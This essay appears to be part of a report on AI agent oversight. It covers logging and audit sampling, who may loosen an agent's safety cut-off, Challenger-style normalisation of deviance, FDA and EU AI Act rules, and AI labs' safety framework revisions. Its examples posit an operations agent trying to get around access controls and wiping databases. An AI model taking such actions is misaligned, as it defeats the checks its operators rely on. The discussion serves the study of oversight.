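An agent can have a clean record because it never attempts anything harmful or because its attempts fail. Suppose the operations agent tries to get around an access control in one of every 1,000 actions, or 9.5 times a day, and succeeds 2% of the time. It gets through about once every five days, and the audit sample would contain such a case only about once every four months. A new model that tried equally often but succeeded 60% of the time would get through nearly six times a day.

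METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment as of July 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the claim was probably right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

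The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Its reasoning still matters for any safety threshold, because a record that depends on a model's limited ability loses much of its value when the model improves. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. When METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, the results could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities.

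A company can be low-risk today and still be close to a change that matters. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The operations company should therefore log failed attempts as well as harmful outcomes. Before it adopts a more capable model, it can restore the states in which the old model failed and run the new one from them in an isolated copy of the system. If the new model often succeeds, the old model's lack of harmful outcomes does not justify keeping the same cut-off.

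### Decisions that logs still support

The other kinds of evidence have weaknesses too. A model can respond to signs that a test is staged, severity models extrapolate, and tests of a safeguard cover only the attacks engineers think of. Logs record what happened in real work, and a company can search them again when it learns what to look for. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three of its four incidents but missed a set of transcripts in which models also had internet access. Anthropic found the fourth only because it had kept those transcripts.

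It is also easier to detect danger from logs than to prove safety. If the true probability of wiping the database were one in a million, the chance of two wipes in a month would be only about 3%. The chance of one would be about 25%, so a single wipe would not disprove the limit, but the company should still stop and investigate.

| Decision | What the log can show | What else the company needs |
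|---|---|---|
| Tighten the cut-off after ordinary harm doubles | That harm has risen, within days or weeks | Nothing more; later labels can correct a mistake |
| Raise the cut-off to 0.025 for reversible actions | The harm rate among newly admitted actions during a trial | Random audits after approval and the power to revoke it |
| Keep the cut-off when a more capable model arrives | How often the old model tried and failed | Tests of the new model from restored states |
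| Let agents build on one another's work | Whether harm is concentrated in certain teams | Tests with shared work; an audit sample spread over many teams |
| Let the agent delete databases without review | Past disasters and near misses | Backups the agent can't reach and tests of that safeguard |

If the company can't get the evidence in the last column, it should keep the review. Suppose only the 95 daily permission changes could give the agent access to the backups. Reviewing all of them costs 190 a day, so review would be worth its cost if it prevented one loss of 2 million every 28 years, even if reviewers caught only half of the dangerous changes.

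## Who may change a threshold, and on what record

The team that runs an agent usually wants a looser threshold, because every escalated action slows its work. It often also has the easiest access to the logs. If that team also picks the audit sample, labels it and signs the approval, error budgets and anchors protect very little, because the team can repeat a failed trial without telling anyone or leave out a week of unfavorable data.

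### Who proposes, who measures and who approves

For the operations agent, the company could divide the work like this.

| Role | May | May not |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer: the team that runs the agent | Propose any cut-off and argue for it | Choose the sample or see trial labels before the verdict |
| Data holder: an audit team under a different manager | Draw samples, store labels, run the agreed tests, keep the error budget | Propose a cut-off or change a test after the trial starts |
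| Approver: an executive who answers for the agent's losses | Accept or refuse the candidate | Approve a value that nobody tested |
| Anyone on call | Pause the agent or lower the cut-off at once | Restart the agent or raise the cut-off |

One person can therefore stop the agent, but loosening its limit takes three parties. A small company may have to give one person two of these roles, but it should at least keep the proposer away from the audit data. Later reviewers can spot an approver's poor judgement from the record, but they will struggle to tell whether someone chose the sample to get the answer they wanted.

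The agent and its monitor hold none of these roles, although an AI system may draft proposals, as in Lanotte's procedure. *Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) sets out a contract for high-risk agents that bars any learned component from authorising a consequential action or changing its own limits. If a required reviewer misses the deadline, the action waits or stops and is not approved by default. An approval also lapses if the software, the rules or the inputs change before anyone acts on it.

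Zabolotnii also argues against approving anything on a total score, because a good result in one area can then offset a failure in another. In a test on invented file changes by a coding agent, a rule that added up weighted risk signals let through 56 of the 63 changes it should have blocked. This was partly due to the rule's settings. When tuned in hindsight, it did exactly as well as a rule that required every check to pass. Neither rule could catch a fault that no check looked for, and on new cases written by another company's model, both let through 35 of 79 faulty changes. A company should therefore give people a place to record concerns that no test covers, in addition to keeping the separate test for protected actions.

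Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's framework for catastrophic risks, divides these roles less sharply. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its mission. But the same two people decide whether a risk assessment is adequate, and the officer also interprets the policy. Staff can, however, report breaches anonymously to someone other than the officer. A third party reviews compliance with the procedures about once a year, and external reviewers of risk reports cannot have a financial interest in the company.

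### A revision record, filled in

Every proposal, including those that fail, needs a record. The example below is the record for the earlier proposal to raise the operations agent's cut-off to 0.025 after the odds of harm have halved. Its dates and results are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Change | Cut-off from 0.020 to 0.025; risk limit stays at 0.02 |
| Reason | Saves 140 a day in reviews and adds about 79 in expected harm |
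| Versions covered | Agent 4.1 and monitor 2.3; approval lapses if either changes |
| Trial | 1–28 September 2026; candidate and tests fixed on 31 August |
| Newly admitted actions | 22 harmful among 1,960 (1.1%); bettor's wealth 96, against a required 80 |
| Protected actions | 2 harmful among 475 (0.4%); bettor's wealth 85, against a required 80 |
| Comparison with the anchor | Harmful actions a day: 38 at launch, 19.5 last quarter, about 20.3 expected after the change |
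| Earlier revisions | One temporary cut to 0.01, now expired; no earlier loosening |
| Error budget | 1.25% used by this trial; 3.75% left for the year |
| Dissent | Head of the review team: the trial missed month-end maintenance, the agent's riskiest work |
| Decision | Approved on 5 October 2026, except for the last two days of each month |
| Expiry | 5 April 2027; the cut-off then returns to 0.02 unless a new trial passes |

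The dissent changed the decision here, but the company should keep it on record either way, because a later investigator would want to know that someone had raised month-end maintenance before the change.

Writing out the reason also shows that the change gains little, about 61 a day. If a careful label costs at least as much as an ordinary review, the 1,960 labels for newly admitted actions cost at least 3,920, which takes about 64 days to recover. A company that replaces its agent's model every two months would lose the approval before recovering that cost, so it would do better to keep its current cut-off.

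A record of a changed threshold needs the old wording as much as the old number. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* is a public archive of safety goals that the company has completed or changed. One entry keeps the full text of a February 2026 goal to build an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as the company's outside bug hunters. It also gives the target date of 1 January 2027, the completion date of 6 October 2026 and the date the company removed the goal from its current list. Readers can compare the result with the original goal, although Anthropic itself judged whether it had met that goal.

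### How damaged seals became normal

A safety limit can gradually loosen even when the record is complete. The sociologist Diane Vaughan showed this in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing seven people.

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, and the design did not allow for hot gas damaging them. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found a ring eroded by about a twentieth of an inch. They ran tests, concluded that a ring would still seal with nearly twice that damage, and accepted the erosion. As more shuttles came back safely with damaged rings, engineers accepted a wider range of damage. In 1985, gas burned past a main ring and eroded its backup. NASA then imposed a formal constraint on launches, but waived it flight after flight.

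On the evening before Challenger's last launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's boosters, advised against launching below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest earlier launch. NASA managers challenged their evidence, which was weak by the agency's usual standards, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the advice.

In Vaughan's account, managers mostly followed the rules, and each acceptance of damage went through formal review. Vaughan called the process the normalisation of deviance, in which people keep accepting departures from a standard until the departures become the standard. Vaughan stresses that hindsight makes the pattern look clearer than it did to the people involved. Still, a reviewer could have seen more easily how far the standard had moved by comparing the 1985 damage with the original design instead of with the previous few flights. The comparison with the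 anchor in the revision record serves the same purpose.

It also matters what happens when the evidence is thin. The engineers could not prove that cold was dangerous, and the launch went ahead. For the operations agent, the cut-off stays at 0.02 if there is too little evidence.

### Changes that the FDA approves in advance

Another way to resist pressure is to settle the procedure before anyone wants a particular answer. The FDA lets makers of medical devices do this with a predetermined change control plan. Its 2019 proposal left the contents of such a protocol open. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) now recommends three parts for AI-enabled devices:

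- a description of the planned modifications
- the methods for developing, validating and implementing them
- an assessment of their impact.

FDA reviews the plan with the application for the device. If the maker follows the plan, it can then make each listed change without a new application. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the guidance also covers when a change still needs a new submission. A maker generally can't use the plan to give the device a new purpose, and rewriting the plan usually means going back to FDA. If an update fails the plan's acceptance criteria, the maker should record the failure and not release the update.

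Makers of many devices win clearance by showing that a new device is substantially equivalent to an older one. Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the law behind these plans, requires them to compare the new device with the version of the older one that FDA reviewed, not a version changed later under a plan. This stops unreviewed updates to one company's device from becoming the basis for comparison for another's.

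The guidance leaves the statistical triggers to the maker and the FDA reviewer. It sets no general false alarm rate, smallest drift worth catching, number of labels, or method for dividing an error budget among successive updates. Two approved plans could therefore differ greatly in how quickly they detect the same decline. A weak protocol, once approved, could also let through a series of weak updates.

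### Logging and monitoring under the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring after sale. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for a suitable period, generally at least six months.

Article 72 requires providers to have a post-market monitoring plan and to collect and analyse performance data for as long as the system is in use. Article 73 also requires providers to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of learning of an incident and sooner in the most serious cases.

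None of these duties for high-risk systems applies yet, because an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, *The National Law Review*, 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in hiring or credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as machinery. An agent that maintains an ordinary company's servers would probably not count as high-risk.

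Even where they apply, these articles don't specify a drift test, a sample size or an alarm limit. Article 12 lists minimum log fields only for certain biometric systems, so a provider of another kind of system could keep a lawful log without audit probabilities or later outcome labels. The reporting duty covers single serious events, so a doubling of small harms might never trigger it. Six months is also short for this purpose, because a company that deleted its launch records after that time could no longer recheck its anchor rate.

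### How three AI companies revised their frameworks

AI companies' published frameworks for catastrophic risk set capability thresholds for whole models. If a model could help a novice build a biological weapon, for example, the company promises stronger safeguards. Catastrophes are too rare to provide enough logged outcomes, so these thresholds rest mainly on evaluations, expert judgement and forecasts. The charts and trials used for the operations agent can't show where these thresholds should be, but the question of who may change them is the same.

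Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023 and has revised it eight times since. On 2 December 2026, it still listed version 3.4, from July, as current (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and a full revision in April 2025. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and made major revisions in February and September 2025.

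| Revision | Direction | Reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024: up to six months between full evaluations instead of three | Looser | Short intervals led to rushed tests |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025: recommended security levels for each threshold | Tighter | Thieves could strip the safeguards from a stolen model |
| OpenAI, April 2025: persuasion no longer a tracked risk | Looser | Usage rules and model behaviour policies suit it better |
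| Anthropic, May 2025: security standard no longer covers any sophisticated insiders | Looser | Few employees could steal a model, and the main threat was mass misuse |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025: new threshold for harmful manipulation; safety reviews for some internal uses | Tighter | Models might change people's beliefs at scale; internal research use also carries risk |
| Anthropic, February 2026: no commitment to pause; regular risk reports | Looser on action, tighter on disclosure | Pausing alone could let less careful developers set the pace |
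| Anthropic, April 2026: the Trust can demand external review | Tighter | None in the change log |

OpenAI and Google DeepMind made opposite decisions about closely related risks within five months, and neither had outcome data that could show which was right.

The first revision in the table followed a missed deadline. Anthropic (2026) records that the company finished one round of evaluations three days late and then extended the interval from three months to six. The explanation is plausible, since the extra days had improved the tests. But when a limit doubles after a three-day miss, the record should still show the original value years later, as Anthropic's page does.

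Outside critics have found changes that companies did not announce. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, pointed out in 2025 that the company had stopped requiring tests of fine-tuned models unless it planned to release their weights, and had left this out of its list of changes. Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows such commitments closely, called the first version of Google DeepMind's framework "weak and unambitious" because it committed the company to so little. Counting loosened commitments can make a vague framework look better than it is, because it has fewer commitments to loosen.

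All three companies' policies also make some allowance for competitors that take fewer precautions. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the governance researchers Williams and Freund, traces the history of Anthropic's allowance. The first version of the policy let the company loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. The second let it do so if a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

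Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* went further. The earlier policy (2025) had described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The rewrite dropped that language and moved protection against state-level theft of models to a list of recommendations for the whole industry. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always been able to revise the policy, but that readers could easily have thought it was "binding ourselves to the mast".

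Williams and Freund disliked the change at first, mainly because dropping the commitment made it more likely that Anthropic would deploy a model with unacceptable risks. They came to view it more favourably because they had never thought a pause likely, existing safeguards stayed in place, and the old policy had given the company an incentive not to declare that it had reached a threshold. They still object that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to redact.

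### A threshold met by forecast

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is an example of a limit that is hard to tie to logged outcomes. The company added it in October 2024, split it in two in March 2025, merged it again in February 2026 and revised the definition in April and July. The company acknowledged in the July change log that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

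One of the two ways to meet the threshold is a doubling in the pace of AI progress that plausibly comes from AI doing the research. In the policy's example, if effective scale, which combines computing power and better algorithms, normally grows ninefold in a year, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year at double the pace. Anthropic has to compare the actual pace with what it would have expected without much help from AI, which it can't do by testing a model directly.

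In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the older version of this threshold, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and more subjective. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that most of the company's autonomy tests were saturated, meaning models scored too near the top for the results to be informative. Two weeks after that judgement, version 3.0 replaced the threshold with a more demanding one, and the company no longer promised the full safety argument that crossing the old one would have required.

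The new threshold soon became a close call too. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic's public risk report of August put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2, while figures in the private version implied 1.97 by METR's calculation. In the policy's example, an acceleration of 1.97 would produce a 76-fold gain in a year, compared with 81-fold at the threshold. METR's view, mentioned earlier, that Anthropic might already have crossed the threshold concerned mid-July. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that it had not.

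On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, it had said its newest released model did not seem to meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the policy counts an expected doubling as well as an observed one.

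That wording makes sense because a forecast may be the only timely warning of a danger that could grow quickly. Benchmarks measure research that has already happened, and Anthropic admitted in the same series of filings that it had recognized an earlier acceleration only afterwards. But outsiders can't check a forecast as they could check an audit sample. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that it could speed up other developers. Zinner notes that the withheld material included forecasts for future models.

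Amodei (2026) proposes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the law require evaluators inside AI companies, and says that Anthropic, which Amodei runs, has begun working with some. With access like an employee's, these evaluators could at least see the forecasts. In the operations company's terms, they would be closer to an independent data holder if they could also publish what they found.

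### When a fixed rule is the wrong rule

The case for fixed rules is strongest when a limit becomes hard to keep. Williams and Freund argue that the old pause commitment made deploying a model without adequate safeguards more damaging to a company's reputation, and that an actual pause would have been a credible warning. A company loses much of both benefits if it can rewrite the commitment as soon as it would have to pause. A firm minimum launch temperature of 53°F would have kept Challenger on the ground, however weak the engineers' evidence was.

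But some limits are wrong from the start. Anthropic's first policy required its tests to leave a sixfold margin of scale before a dangerous capability. The company later admitted that its evaluations in one area had not been designed to establish that margin, and that the science could not yet support confident predictions of it. It also decided that an early threshold for models that can copy themselves did not justify stricter safeguards, and used it to prompt further study instead. Keeping either rule would have used up effort without clearly making anyone safer.

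A company can also use its discretion to be more cautious. In April 2026, Anthropic stated explicitly that it could pause even when its policy did not require it to. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that, at the end of November, the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. No binding commitment required this decision or prevents the company from reversing it.

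A company can stay free to correct a bad limit without being able to time revisions to its advantage if it applies tighter rules at once but looser rules only to models whose evaluation has not yet begun. Lanotte's procedure similarly leaves cases in progress under the old rule. Anthropic changed its security standard in May 2025, eight days before first activating it, and redefined the research threshold in July 2026, a week before the date for which METR thought a crossing plausible. Neither date shows that pressure drove the revision. With such a delay, the old wording would have applied to the models then under review, so the timing would not have raised that question.
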